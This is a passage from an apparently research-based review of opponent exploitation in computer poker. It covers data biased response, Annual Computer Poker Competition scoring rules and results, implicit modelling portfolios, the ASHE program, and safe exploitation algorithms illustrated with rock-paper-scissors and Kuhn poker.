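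Suppose an opponent has raised in six of nine cases and s is 1. The observed frequency of two-thirds gets a weight of 0.9 and contributes 0.6 to the estimate. The imaginary observation can add between 0 and 0.1, so the estimated chance of a raise lies between 60% and 70%. The free opponent chooses the value in this range that is worst for the player.

Johanson and Bowling proved that data biased response with this rule gives the best guaranteed result over all such priors with a strength of at most s. The method falls between playing a best response to an estimate based on one fixed prior and playing an equilibrium strategy, which allows for every possible prior. The theorem treats each situation separately, so evidence that an opponent bluffs too much in one situation does not change the estimate for a similar one. This is cautious, but it requires observations of every situation the method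 exploits.

### Results with limited data

Against Orange, the one-step rule still overfitted. It makes no assumption about unobserved situations, so the error must have come from relying on frequencies based on very few observations. The other three rules did not overfit, even with P set to 1.

Johanson and Bowling tested the linear rule on the other two problems. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the responses gained very little, but they became only slightly more exploitable as long as P was below 1. Hands from self-play now produced useful responses, though hands against Probe were still better. All the gains were below 20 mbb/g, because there was so little to win from Orange. These experiments used only one opponent, so they are better evidence that the method avoids harm than that it produces large gains.

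Li and Huang ran a broader test in Leduc hold'em, with 24 flawed opponents and 800 hands per match. They compared data biased response, at a constant confidence of 0.5, with a mix that played a best response to the same kind of model half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half. By the end of the matches, the mix was gaining an average of 0.227 chips per hand, compared with 0.193 for data biased response. But the mix was exploitable for up to 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.143 for data biased response.

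Both methods gained much less than the 1.169 chips per hand available to a player who knew the opponents' strategies, and they made a clear profit from just 13 of the 24 opponents. Finding out what to exploit was harder than limiting the risk. The models included only habits that had passed a statistical test. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a rise in the frequency of an action from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations of the relevant situation, while 800 hands provide only tens of these.

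### Amateurs at Poker Academy

The Alberta group also tried data biased response against people. After the 2007 Polaris match, it ran several rooms on Poker Academy Online, a training website where visitors could play its programs for play money. By 2009 the group had records of a million hands that people had played against Polaris. It treated all these people as a single opponent, computed a data biased response to their combined play, and gave the resulting program its own room. Johanson reports the following results:

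| Program | Hands played | Winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007, Pink | 563,461 | 145 ± 14 |
| Polaris 2007, Orange | 582,026 | 155 ± 14 |
| Polaris 2008, switching | 531,598 | 120 ± 14 |
| Data biased response | 35,839 | 341 ± 59 |

The counter-strategy won more than twice as much as any version of Polaris. It used a much cruder abstraction than Polaris 2008, which was playing in another room at the same time. The two programs' win rates differed by 221 mbb/g, a gap far too large to be due to luck.

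However, the trial was not a controlled comparison. Visitors chose their own rooms, so the researchers could not tell whether the same kinds of people had played each program. Visitors knew that Polaris had played professionals, while the group labelled the new program experimental, which may have attracted weaker or less careful players. The new program also played far fewer hands, so a few regular visitors could have greatly affected its average.

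A difference in players would have to be very large to explain the whole result, because even the weakest fifth of Cepheus's regular opponents lost only 225 mbb/g. Much of the extra profit therefore probably came from the counter-strategy.

The new program never adapted to individual opponents, so any advantage it had over Polaris came from exploiting errors that many amateurs share, which it could do from the first hand. The trial provides less evidence about the risk, because Johanson gives no exploitability figure for the program and visitors betting play money had little reason to search for its weaknesses.

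## The Annual Computer Poker Competition: two scoring rules, different winners

The Alberta group could not control who played each of its programs at Poker Academy. A tournament between programs avoids this problem, because every entrant meets the same opponents. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) describes the first contest in what became an annual series. Five teams entered programs for heads-up limit hold'em that year. By 2010 the Annual Computer Poker Competition also covered heads-up no-limit and three-player limit hold'em. Each game had two events with different scoring rules, which often produced different winners.

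### The two rules

In the total bankroll event, a program's score is its average win rate against all the other entrants. The instant runoff starts with the same scores, but the organisers remove the program with the lowest average, recalculate the averages without it, and repeat until one program is left. Weak programs leave early, so results against strong programs decide the runoff.

Suppose three programs enter. Wall plays close to equilibrium, Hunter targets common mistakes, and Novice makes many of them. These are invented results in mbb/g:

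| Program | Against Wall | Against Hunter | Against Novice | Bankroll score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | – | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Hunter | −20 | – | 400 | 190 |
| Novice | −100 | −400 | – | −250 |

Hunter easily wins the bankroll event. The runoff eliminates Novice first, so the 400 mbb/g that Hunter won from Novice no longer counts. Wall then beats Hunter by 20 mbb/g and wins the runoff.

Gibson (2012) notes in *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI* that an exact equilibrium strategy would be optimal in the two-player runoff. One program's winnings are another's losses, so the averages in each round add up to zero, and the lowest is negative unless every program ties. An equilibrium program never averages less than zero in the long run, so it is never eliminated. It has no such advantage in the bankroll event, where Hunter can finish ahead of it without beating it head to head. Gibson's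 team at the University of Alberta therefore often entered two versions of its program, Hyperborean. The runoff version was an approximate equilibrium, and the bankroll version was meant to take more from weak players.

The competition's conditions made it difficult for programs to adapt to their opponents. According to *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems* (Bard, 2016), a match usually lasted 3,000 hands, a program could use an average of seven seconds per hand, and the organisers wiped its memory before every match. An adaptive program therefore had to learn about its opponent from scratch in each match.

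### Limit hold'em in 2010 and 2012

Johanson offered to calculate the exact exploitability of the programs in the 2010 limit events, and several developers agreed. The table combines Johanson's figures with the placings that the Computer Poker Research Group (2010) at Alberta published. The match results have margins of error between 2 and 6 mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO | Placing |
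|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff version | 135 | −3 | 2 | Third in runoff |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | 141 | −1 | 9 | Second in bankroll |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 | 1 | Second in runoff |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | 7 | First in runoff |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 | −32 | Not in top three |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 | – | First in bankroll |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 | −125 | Not in top three |

PULPO won the bankroll event although it was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. Its developer, Marv Andersen, gave it a pure strategy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. This makes a program easier to exploit, but PULPO did better against weak opponents. It won 125 mbb/g from Littlerock, while Rockhopper won 77 and the runoff version of Hyperborean won 70. PULPO lost slightly to Rockhopper, but a loss like that matters less in a bankroll event than in a runoff.

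Rockhopper won the runoff even though it was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean, and the least exploitable of the seven programs won neither event. Rockhopper's weaknesses hardly mattered because none of the other programs in the table beat it.

In 2012, Slumbot, an approximate equilibrium program by the independent hobbyist Eric Jackson, won both limit events. It was also the least exploitable of the four programs that Johanson measured, at 91 mbb/g, compared with 106 for Hyperborean, 249 for ZBot and 324 for Littlerock. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* reports that Jackson used low-end computers and stored the strategy on disk because memory was limited. The computation took four months, but the disk space allowed Slumbot to distinguish many more hands than its rivals could.

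The bankroll results were also much closer together in 2012 than a year earlier. Slumbot won with an average of 29 mbb/g, and the last-placed program lost 38. In 2011, the winner had averaged 276 and the worst program had lost 738. Bard suggests that most of the 2012 entrants may have been close to equilibrium, or that nobody managed to exploit the ones that weren't. Because there was so little to win from the weakest programs, the bankroll event rewarded much the same qualities as the runoff.

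The 2012 no-limit field still included weak programs, and the two scoring rules produced different winners. Hyperborean did not lose to any other entrant and won the runoff. It came second to Little.Rock in the bankroll event. According to IEEE Spectrum, Little.Rock took a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries.

### No-limit hold'em in 2016 and 2017

The first published results of the 2016 no-limit runoff were wrong. Waugh (2016) explains in *ACPC 2016* that the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs all used the same sequence of cards, so thousands of hands provided almost no new information. After replaying the matches with different cards, the organisers ranked Baby Tartanian8 first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and this order was statistically significant. Spice and Froelich report in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* that Baby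 Tartanian8 also won the bankroll event.

In 2017, thirteen programs took part. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, lists both sets of scores. These are the results for seven of the programs, in the order of the runoff:

| Program | Bankroll score (mbb/g) | Runoff score (mbb/g) | Opponents in runoff score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermission | 330 | 0 | 0 |
| Feste | 305 | −35 | 1 |
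| HITCZ | 246 | −68 | 2 |
| RobotShark | 245 | −48 | 3 |
| PokerBot5 | 327 | −209 | 4 |
| Slumbot | 34 | −107 | 5 |
| ASHE | 139 | −198 | 7 |

The two columns of scores can't be compared directly because they average over different opponents. The bankroll score covers all twelve other programs, while the runoff score covers only those that finished higher. Feste's runoff score of −35 is its result against Intermission alone. Intermission's runoff score is zero because no program finished above it, not because it broke even.

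PokerBot5 came second in the bankroll event, so close to Intermission that Waugh had only about 65% confidence in their order. It finished fifth in the runoff, after losing an average of 209 mbb/g to the four programs above it. The two scores together imply that it won roughly 600 mbb/g from the eight programs below it.

Those eight included Slumbot, which was eliminated with an average of −107. PokerBot5 survived that round, so its average against the same group can't have been lower. Given its losses to the top four, PokerBot5 must have beaten Slumbot by at least 300 mbb/g. Slumbot approximated an equilibrium, but a no-limit hold'em program can do that and still have large weaknesses, as local best response had shown for an earlier version of Slumbot.

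Intermission led under both rules in 2017, so one program can both beat strong opponents and profit from weak ones. The scores aren't enough to explain how it did this.

### Implicit modelling

The Alberta group built its later bankroll entries around implicit modelling, which Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) describe in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*. They prepared a small portfolio of counter-strategies in advance, and during a match their program estimated only how much each one would win from the current opponent. A portfolio of four strategies requires four estimates, however complicated the game is. Modelling an opponent's whole strategy requires far more hands than a match provides.

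The counter-strategies were built from records of thirteen programs from the 2010 competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each and all the cards visible. Each counter-strategy was a data biased response to one program, which limits risk by relying on the data only where there is enough of it. Each response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/g within its abstraction, which limited the potential loss from choosing the wrong one.

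A large portfolio takes longer to explore, so Bard and colleagues also made a smaller one, with four responses instead of thirteen. Calculating a data biased response also produces an imitation of the program in the data, and they used these imitations as test opponents. They first chose the response that won the most in total against all the imitations. They then repeatedly added the response that most improved the total, assuming that their program would always pick the best available response for each opponent. A strong response added little if it beat the same opponents as one already chosen.

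During play, the program updates its estimates for the whole portfolio after every hand. It uses imaginary observations, the technique from Polaris that also counts the other cards the program could have held. Unlike Polaris, it doesn't select one strategy at a time. It plays a mixture in which

weight of a strategy ∝ exp(η × its estimated total winnings)

The number η controls how quickly the program commits to the strategy that is ahead. No weight can fall below 2%, so the program sometimes tries each action that any of its strategies would take. This minimum solves a problem with Polaris, which learned nothing about actions it never tried.

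Bard and colleagues tested the method in 3,000-hand matches against the imitations, first against the four that matched the small portfolio and then against all thirteen. The margins of error are at most about 7 mbb/g.

| Program | Four imitations (mbb/g) | Thirteen imitations (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 369 | 174 |
| One fixed response to the pooled data of four programs | 683 | 275 |
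| Large portfolio | 660 | 290 |
| Small portfolio | 733 | 293 |

The small portfolio won far more than equilibrium play in both tests, but the single fixed response achieved about 85% of that improvement. Most of the benefit came from knowing in advance which mistakes programs tend to make, and only a small part came from identifying the opponent.

### Whether it would have won in 2011

After each competition, the organisers kept the entered programs available on a server for further matches. Bard and colleagues used this server to play their two portfolios against the 2011 limit programs, then recalculated the bankroll scores as if each portfolio had replaced Alberta's entry. That entry had finished third with 224 mbb/g, behind Calamari with 276 and Sartre with 270.

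The small portfolio scored 317 ± 5, while Calamari scored 277 ± 4 against the same field. The large portfolio scored 290 ± 11 to Calamari's 275 ± 5, a lead that is not statistically significant. Bard and colleagues conclude that their program would have won the event.

This is a fair conclusion for the small portfolio. Its responses came entirely from 2010 data, so it had not been fitted to the programs it met. One entrant failed to run on the server and had to be left out, but its absence did not change the order of the original results. The test was still retrospective and covered one field with several very weak programs.

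Implicit modelling programs did less well when they were actually entered in limit hold'em, finishing fourth in the bankroll event in 2012 and third in 2013 and 2014. According to IEEE Spectrum, the 2012 program won more from a few opponents by adapting, but Alberta's approximate equilibrium would have done better in many matches.

Andersen's programs were more successful, winning the limit bankroll event in 2010 (PULPO), 2011 (Calamari), 2013 (listed as "marv") and 2014 (Escabeche). Bard describes them as fixed strategies made by training a neural network to imitate earlier winners, and says it is unclear why they exploit weak opponents better than the programs they imitate. The organisers wanted the bankroll event to encourage adaptive programs, but programs that did not adapt won its limit version every year from 2010 to 2014, including Slumbot in 2012.

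Alberta also won the three-player limit bankroll event in 2013 and 2014 with a fixed strategy, a data biased response to the pooled play of all 2011 and 2012 entrants. It averaged 296 mbb/g in 2013, and the runner-up averaged 161.

### A limit on winnings from one opponent

A single broken program can decide a bankroll event, because whoever exploits it best gains a large lead. Bard calls such programs kingmakers. From 2013, the organisers capped the winnings counted from any one opponent at 750 mbb/g, the amount a player loses by folding every hand. They also added deliberately weak programs to the limit event so that entrants would have something to exploit.

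The cap decided who won the 2013 limit event. Without it, Feste would have finished first with 210 mbb/g, ahead of Andersen's program with 200. With it, Feste's score fell to 179 and Andersen won. The no-limit rankings changed even more:

| Year and program | Score with cap (mbb/g) | Rank with cap | Score without cap (mbb/g) | Rank without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Slumbot | 312 | 1 | 475 | 5 |
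| 2013, Hyperborean | 297 | 2 | 1,474 | 1 |
| 2014, Tartanian7 | 342 | 1 | 498 | 4 |
| 2014, Hyperborean | 162 | 7 | 944 | 1 |
| 2014, SartreNLExp | 130 | 9 | 693 | 2 |

Hyperborean and SartreNLExp were adaptive, while Slumbot and Tartanian7 played fixed approximate equilibria. The cap removed most of the reward for exploiting very weak programs, because an equilibrium program often won close to 750 mbb/g from them. It also influenced Alberta's choice of counter-strategy. In tests without the cap, a more aggressive one had earned much more, but the team chose a milder one that lost less to strong opponents.

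The 2013 no-limit events also allow a direct comparison of equilibrium and exploitative play, which the Libratus match did not. Both versions of Hyperborean included the same approximate equilibrium. The runoff version relied on it unless an opponent made many minimum-sized bets. The bankroll version used implicit modelling to mix it with a data biased response to earlier entrants. They played the same twelve opponents, and these are some of the results:

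| Opponent | Runoff version (mbb/g) | Bankroll version (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Nyx | 67 | −184 |
| Slumbot | 20 | −179 |
| Tartanian6 | 38 | −105 |
| Sartre | 177 | 974 |
| Entropy | 196 | 1,157 |
| liacc | 3,204 | 5,709 |
| HITSZ CS 13 | 542 | 8,927 |
| Average of all twelve | 472 | 1,474 |

The exploitative version won three times as much overall as the equilibrium version, but it lost to five opponents by statistically significant margins, while the equilibrium version lost to none. About 90% of the difference in winnings came from two extremely weak programs, liacc and HITSZ CS 13. Against the other ten opponents, the exploitative version still averaged 306 mbb/g, compared with 192 for the equilibrium version.

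The program lost more to strong opponents than it needed to, since it could have switched entirely to the equilibrium strategy if it had recognised Slumbot or Nyx at once. In Alberta's tests, the data biased response alone lost more than 500 mbb/g to several approximate equilibria. The mixture lost less than 200 mbb/g, so Bard infers that the program shifted towards the safer strategy during a match.

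### ASHE

ASHE, the program that finished sixth in the 2017 bankroll event, models its opponents explicitly. *Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, 2018) describes several versions. ASHE 2.0 records what happened after each sequence of bets, including how often the opponent later folded and how strong the opponent's hand was when both players showed their cards. Two neural networks use these records and the current hand to estimate how likely the opponent is to fold to a bet and how likely ASHE is to win if the cards are shown. ASHE then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

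There are no correct answers to train such networks on, so Li used an evolutionary method. A population of programs with different networks played against a varied set of flawed opponents. The programs that won the most survived, and Li created the next generation by combining and randomly altering them.

The best version of ASHE 2.0 won between 40% and 2,300% more than Slumbot did against a group of highly exploitable opponents. One opponent switched at random between four bad strategies every 50 hands. After 50 hands, ASHE's strategy won about 1,900 mbb/g against it, no better than Slumbot's. By 300 hands, it won about 9,000 mbb/g. ASHE settled on one strategy that did well against the mixture rather than adapting to each switch.

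ASHE 2.0 also drew with the 2017 version of Slumbot, winning 5 ± 61 mbb/g. ASHE 1.0, which had no such records of betting sequences, had lost to it by 269 ± 80 mbb/g. However, many of the weak opponents were programs that played simple, extreme strategies, and ASHE had also trained against some of them.

The competition was a more independent test. ASHE profited more than Slumbot from the field as a whole, scoring 139 mbb/g in the bankroll event to Slumbot's 34, though five programs still beat ASHE there. Slumbot finished two places above ASHE in the runoff.

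### Programs and people as opponents

The competition is good evidence that the best strategy depends on who else is playing. A player who accepts any opponent is like an entrant in the bankroll event, while the specialists who faced Libratus were more like the last entrants left in a runoff.

Results against the weakest programs are a poor guide to results against people. In the 2011 limit event, TellBot lost an average of 738 mbb/g, more than three times what the weakest fifth of Cepheus's regular visitors lost. The visitors faced a different opponent, but few people who know the rules play as badly as a faulty program. Hyperborean's advantage in 2013 came mostly from such programs, so it might largely disappear against human amateurs.

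Programs are also easier to study than people, who play far fewer hands and usually hide the cards they fold. Bard and colleagues had millions of hands from each program, including the cards it folded, and many developers entered similar programs year after year. The success of a fixed response to pooled data against programs does seem to carry over to people, since a similar response did well against the amateurs at Poker Academy.

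The competition provides the least evidence about the danger of being exploited in return. Most of the leading entrants used fixed strategies, and even an adaptive one lost everything it had learned after 3,000 hands. PULPO could therefore play a predictable strategy in match after match without facing an opponent that had learned from earlier matches. Human professionals would remember how it played, and those who faced Polaris and Libratus studied the program between sessions.

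## Safe exploitation: risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted Nash response limits how much a program can lose per hand on average, but these losses can add up over a match. Other methods limit the total loss over the match. The program keeps a running budget, departs from equilibrium play only as far as the budget allows, and cuts the budget whenever a departure goes badly.

### An allowance that changes during the match

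McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed an early version of safe exploitation called Safe Policy Selection. They were concerned about opponents too complicated to model, such as one that is also modelling the program. Their method limits how far the program acts on its model of the opponent, without changing how it builds that model.

In each round, the program considers every ε-safe strategy and plays the one that its opponent model rates highest. It then updates ε:

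new ε = old ε + f + (expected payoff − v)

The expected payoff is what the program's strategy earns on average against the action the opponent actually took, regardless of which action the program played. McCracken and Bowling set f, a small extra allowance, to β/t in round t, where β is the furthest a player can fall below the value of the game in one round.

In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the program starts with an ε of 1 and can play anything. Suppose the model recommends paper and the opponent plays scissors. Then ε becomes 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. If the model still recommends paper, the program now plays paper 75% of the time and rock 25%, which loses an average of 0.5 to scissors, the worst reply. If the opponent had played rock instead, ε would have risen to 2.5, and the program could have kept playing paper every time.

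Each strategy the program plays can lose at most the current ε, so its expected losses never exceed the sum of these allowances. Over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, that sum is about 7.5 points. It grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so in a long match the guaranteed average approaches the value of the game.

McCracken and Bowling tested the method on 24 opponent-modelling programs from an international rock-paper-scissors contest. Each program played 1,000 rounds against each of the others and against a player who threw at random, and the researchers averaged the results of 50 such tournaments. The random player, which follows the equilibrium strategy, finished 20th out of 25. The researchers then repeated the tournaments with one program at a time using Safe Policy Selection, and again with Hedge, an older algorithm that shifts between following the model and throwing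 at random according to which has done better. These are the total scores for some of the programs:

| Program | Unmodified | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| MegaHAL | 2,751 | 2,838 | 2,632 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| ZQ Bot | −260 | 1,742 | 1,127 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Safe Policy Selection significantly improved 15 of the 24 programs and significantly harmed none. With it, RussRocker4 lost to Iocaine Powder by 14 points a match instead of 519, and still beat Peterbot by 992. Hedge improved 12 programs but significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. Its guarantee for a match of this length is also looser, at about 37 points. But Hedge guarantees a result close to what the model alone would have earned, and Safe Policy Selection does not. In one match, Knucklehead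 won 803 points from Peterbot unaided and only 279 with Safe Policy Selection, probably because small changes in its play set off different behaviour in Peterbot.

### Gifts and the limits of safe exploitation

A possible loss of 7.5 points is small, but it means the method is safe only in the long run. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012; journal version 2015) required safety over a match of any fixed length. A program is safe in this sense if its expected total over T rounds is at least T times the value of the game, against every opponent. It can risk a loss in one round if it has earned enough above the game's value in earlier rounds.

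The two researchers had earlier conjectured that no program could exploit opponents under such a guarantee, but their later work disproved this. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, summarise the condition from that work. Safe exploitation is possible when the opponent plays a gift strategy, a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's. That equilibrium strategy then earns more than the value of the game, and the player can risk the surplus.

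Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every reply to the equilibrium strategy is a best response. A player who has only thrown at random has therefore earned zero on average, even if the opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row. If the player now favours paper, the opponent might switch to scissors for that round and throw at random for the rest of the match, which would bring the player's expected total below zero. Since the guarantee has to cover this opponent too, the player can never leave the equilibrium. Safe Policy Selection can leave it only because the allowance f lets it risk an amount that the opponent has not given away.

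The condition also excludes many weak poker players. Equilibrium play won almost nothing from Caen and colleagues' "maniac", which made only frequency mistakes, so a strictly safe program would have had very little to risk against it.

Whether an opponent's action is a gift depends on the strategy it is played against. Calling a large bet with a poor hand may lose money to an equilibrium player but be the right reply to someone who bluffs constantly. The program therefore has to judge each of the opponent's actions against the strategy the program was playing at the time, which may already have departed from equilibrium.

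### Risking what has been won in expectation

Ganzfried and Sandholm called one of their algorithms "Risk What You've Won in Expectation". It works like Safe Policy Selection without the allowance f. The budget, k, starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Among all strategies that are exploitable for at most k, the program plays the one that earns the most against its opponent model.
2. It observes what the opponent does and updates the model.
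3. It adds to k the expected payoff of its strategy against the opponent's action, minus the value of the game.

The budget, k, is the running total of expected payoffs above the game's value. The program can't lose more than k in a round, so the total never falls below zero.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can also forfeit a round, which gives the program one point whatever it throws. Throwing at random is still the equilibrium strategy and the game's value is still zero, but a forfeit is now a gift. In the match below, the program expects the opponent to favour rock throughout.

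| Round | Budget before | Program's strategy | Opponent's action | Expected payoff | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Random | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Random | Forfeit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Always paper | Rock | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Random | Rock | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper can lose at most one point per round, so after one forfeit by the opponent, the program can play paper for one round without risking more than it has gained. The win in round 3 lets it do so for another round. When the opponent switches to scissors, the program loses what it has gained and goes back to throwing at random, with an expected total of exactly zero.

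If the opponent really plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a round of always-paper is twice as likely to raise the budget as to lower it. A single forfeit then gives the program at least an even chance of being able to keep playing always-paper for the rest of the match, however long that is.

The budget also prevents an opponent from profiting by making deliberate mistakes as bait, a trap that worried Brown and Sandholm. Against this algorithm, the opponent loses at least as much on average from those mistakes as it can win back from the trap.

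The program can still end up with less than equilibrium play would have earned. A player who threw at random in all six rounds would have kept the point from the forfeit and finished one point ahead on average. Safety guarantees only the value of the game, so a program with a poor opponent model can lose the gifts it has received.

### Why lucky winnings don't count

Using the program's actual winnings as the budget breaks the guarantee, because a player can win without receiving a gift.

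In two rounds of plain rock-paper-scissors, a player might throw at random in the first round, then play paper in the second after a win and throw at random after a tie or loss. An opponent who knows this plays scissors after losing the first round. If the player wins the first round, they lose the second, for a total of 0. If the first round is a tie, their average total is also 0, and if they lose it, their average total is −1. These three cases are equally likely, so the player averages −1/3 overall, although the value of the game is zero.

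The damage grows with the length of the match. Over 1,000 rounds against the same kind of opponent, a player who plays paper whenever ahead would lose about 20 points on average, because the opponent takes back each lucky win while the player's unlucky losses remain.

The third step avoids this by using the expected payoff, averaged over the player's own possible throws. A random throw against rock therefore counts as zero, whether it wins or loses.

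### Counting gifts in poker

In poker, the calculation also has to remove the luck of the deal, and a single hand shows only what the opponent did with one set of cards, not what they would have done with others. The algorithms that Jeary and Turrini describe calculate what the program would earn on average, over all possible deals, against an opponent who repeats the observed actions with the observed cards and otherwise plays a best response to the program's strategy, which is the worst case for the program. The program subtracts the value of the game from this average and adds the result to its budget.

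Kuhn poker is small enough to show the effect. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of a king, a queen and a jack. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet, and whoever faces a bet must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The second player has the advantage of seeing the first player's action, so the game's value to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand.

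In one equilibrium, the first player always bets with a king, bluffs with a jack a third of the time and always checks with a queen. Suppose the second player calls every bet. Calling with a jack is a gift, because the jack can't win and the caller loses an extra chip. The first player has the king and the second player has the jack in one deal out of six, so this habit gives away an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand.

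When the program first sees the opponent call with a jack, it wins an extra chip but credits itself with only 1/6 of a chip, which is what calling with a jack in this situation costs an opponent who makes no other mistakes. The program sees such a call in only one hand out of six, so its budget grows by an average of 1/36 of a chip per hand, a sixth of what the opponent is giving away. The method is safe because the average credit is never more than the program's true expected winnings above the value.

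Even a small credit can be useful. If the first player stops bluffing with the jack and changes nothing else, the new strategy is exploitable for 1/18 of a chip per hand, so a credit of 1/6 lets the player use it for at least three hands. Against an opponent who calls every bet, it saves 1/9 of a chip per hand, because the player would have bluffed on one hand in nine and lost an extra chip each time.

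When the player holds the jack, the opponent can't, so the saving comes from the opponent's habit of calling too often with the queen. The opponent's gifts with one card can therefore offset the risk of exploiting a frequency mistake it makes with another.

### When the opponent's cards stay hidden

Gifts are harder to count when the opponent's folded cards stay hidden. In Kuhn poker, folding a king is a serious mistake because the king can't lose, but folding a jack is correct. A program that observes only the fold can't distinguish between the two.

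To stay safe, the program can calculate the credit for each card the opponent might have held and use the smallest. For a fold, the smallest credit is zero, since the opponent may have held a jack and been right to fold it. The program still wins the pot when the opponent folds wrongly, but it can't risk those winnings. This restriction is a considerable handicap in Texas hold'em, where folding too often is a common error.

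A program can avoid the problem by limiting the risk of each strategy instead of estimating what the opponent has given away. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every strategy the program uses, including those it plays to gather information, to have a worst-case result within a fixed distance of its starting strategy's. As with restricted Nash response, however, nothing limits the total loss over a match.

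### When to use the budget

Risk What You've Won in Expectation uses whatever budget it has in every round. This requires finding the best response within a limit on exploitability, which is harder to calculate than an ordinary best response. McCracken and Bowling could calculate this for rock-paper-scissors with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. For larger games, they suggested searching a smaller set of strategies that all stay within the limit.

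Jeary and Turrini adapted two other algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that switch between equilibrium play and a full best response. One of them, Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible, plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against the opponent model until the budget covers one round of the full best response. With a budget of half a point in the forfeit game, it would keep throwing at random, while Risk What You've Won in Expectation would already favour paper.

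Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation waits until the budget covers a full best response in every remaining round, then exploits the opponent until the end. If the opponent forfeits once in 100 rounds, the program plays always-paper only in the last round. Waiting gives the program more time to study the opponent, but leaves it few rounds in which to profit and no winnings from early exploitation to reinvest.

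### Tests in Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini compared the three approaches in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. They used the same types of opponent as Ganzfried and Sandholm:

- The random opponent chose every action with equal probability.
- The slightly flawed opponent stayed within 0.2 of an approximate equilibrium strategy's probabilities at each decision.
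- The switching opponent played at random for 100 hands, then played a perfect best response for 900.
- The equilibrium opponent played an approximate equilibrium strategy throughout.

Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the researchers repeated it 40,000 times. The program always played first, so the value of the game was negative for it. It saw the opponent's card after every hand. The results below are for programs that began with a nearly exact equilibrium strategy. They are in thousandths of a chip per hand, with all margins of error below 1.

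| Game and method | Random | Slightly flawed | Switching | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cards: equilibrium only | 140.7 | −37.6 | −41.2 | −61.1 |
| Six cards: exploit at the end | 171.7 | −37.0 | −42.0 | −61.1 |
| Six cards: full exploitation when possible | 201.7 | −36.6 | −39.7 | −61.1 |
| Six cards: use the budget every hand | 270.1 | −36.0 | −35.2 | −60.9 |
| Four bet sizes: equilibrium only | 238.9 | −26.9 | −17.6 | −55.6 |
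| Four bet sizes: exploit at the end | 320.6 | −26.5 | −28.7 | −55.6 |
| Four bet sizes: full exploitation when possible | 445.3 | −17.5 | −7.1 | −55.1 |
| Four bet sizes: use the budget every hand | 582.6 | −9.7 | 2.4 | −55.6 |

Using the budget in every hand earned the most from all three flawed opponents in both games. It roughly doubled the program's winnings from the random opponent. The slightly flawed opponent gave away much less, and in the six-card game even the best method gained only 0.0016 chips over equilibrium play. No method could gain anything against the equilibrium opponent.

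The switching opponent was the hardest test of safety, because it made its mistakes early and then played perfectly against whatever the program did. Every method finished above the value of the game, which is about −61 in the six-card version and −56 in the other. Using the budget in every hand did better than pure equilibrium play, probably because the program won more during the first 100 hands than it gave back afterwards.

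Exploiting at the end did worse than equilibrium play against this opponent. The program saved its budget while the opponent was playing at random, then used it after the opponent had stopped making mistakes. According to Jeary and Turrini, the original version of the algorithm had the same weakness.

### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

All of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, because the program needs a completely safe strategy when its budget is zero. Programs for large poker games have only approximate equilibria. Jeary and Turrini therefore replaced the value of the game with the worst-case result of the program's own starting strategy and kept the rest of the method. They call an algorithm "prime-safe" if it guarantees at least this result on average over the match. A similar standard, adaptation safety, compares a program's exploitability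 with what it would be if the program did not try to exploit anyone.

They produced flawed starting strategies by solving smaller games, with only three cards or one bet size, and translating the solutions to the full games. The table shows how these strategies did, in thousandths of a chip per hand, on their own and when the program used its budget in every hand.

| Starting strategy | Guaranteed result | Random opponent: alone | Random opponent: exploiting | Switching opponent: alone | Switching opponent: exploiting |
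|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cards, nearly exact | −61.1 | 140.7 | 270.1 | −41.2 | −35.2 |
| Six cards, from three-card game | −97.8 | 35.6 | 481.3 | −84.5 | −47.2 |
| Four bet sizes, nearly exact | −55.6 | 238.9 | 582.6 | −17.6 | 2.4 |
| Four bet sizes, from one-size game | −297.2 | 432.3 | 662.2 | −223.2 | −154.7 |

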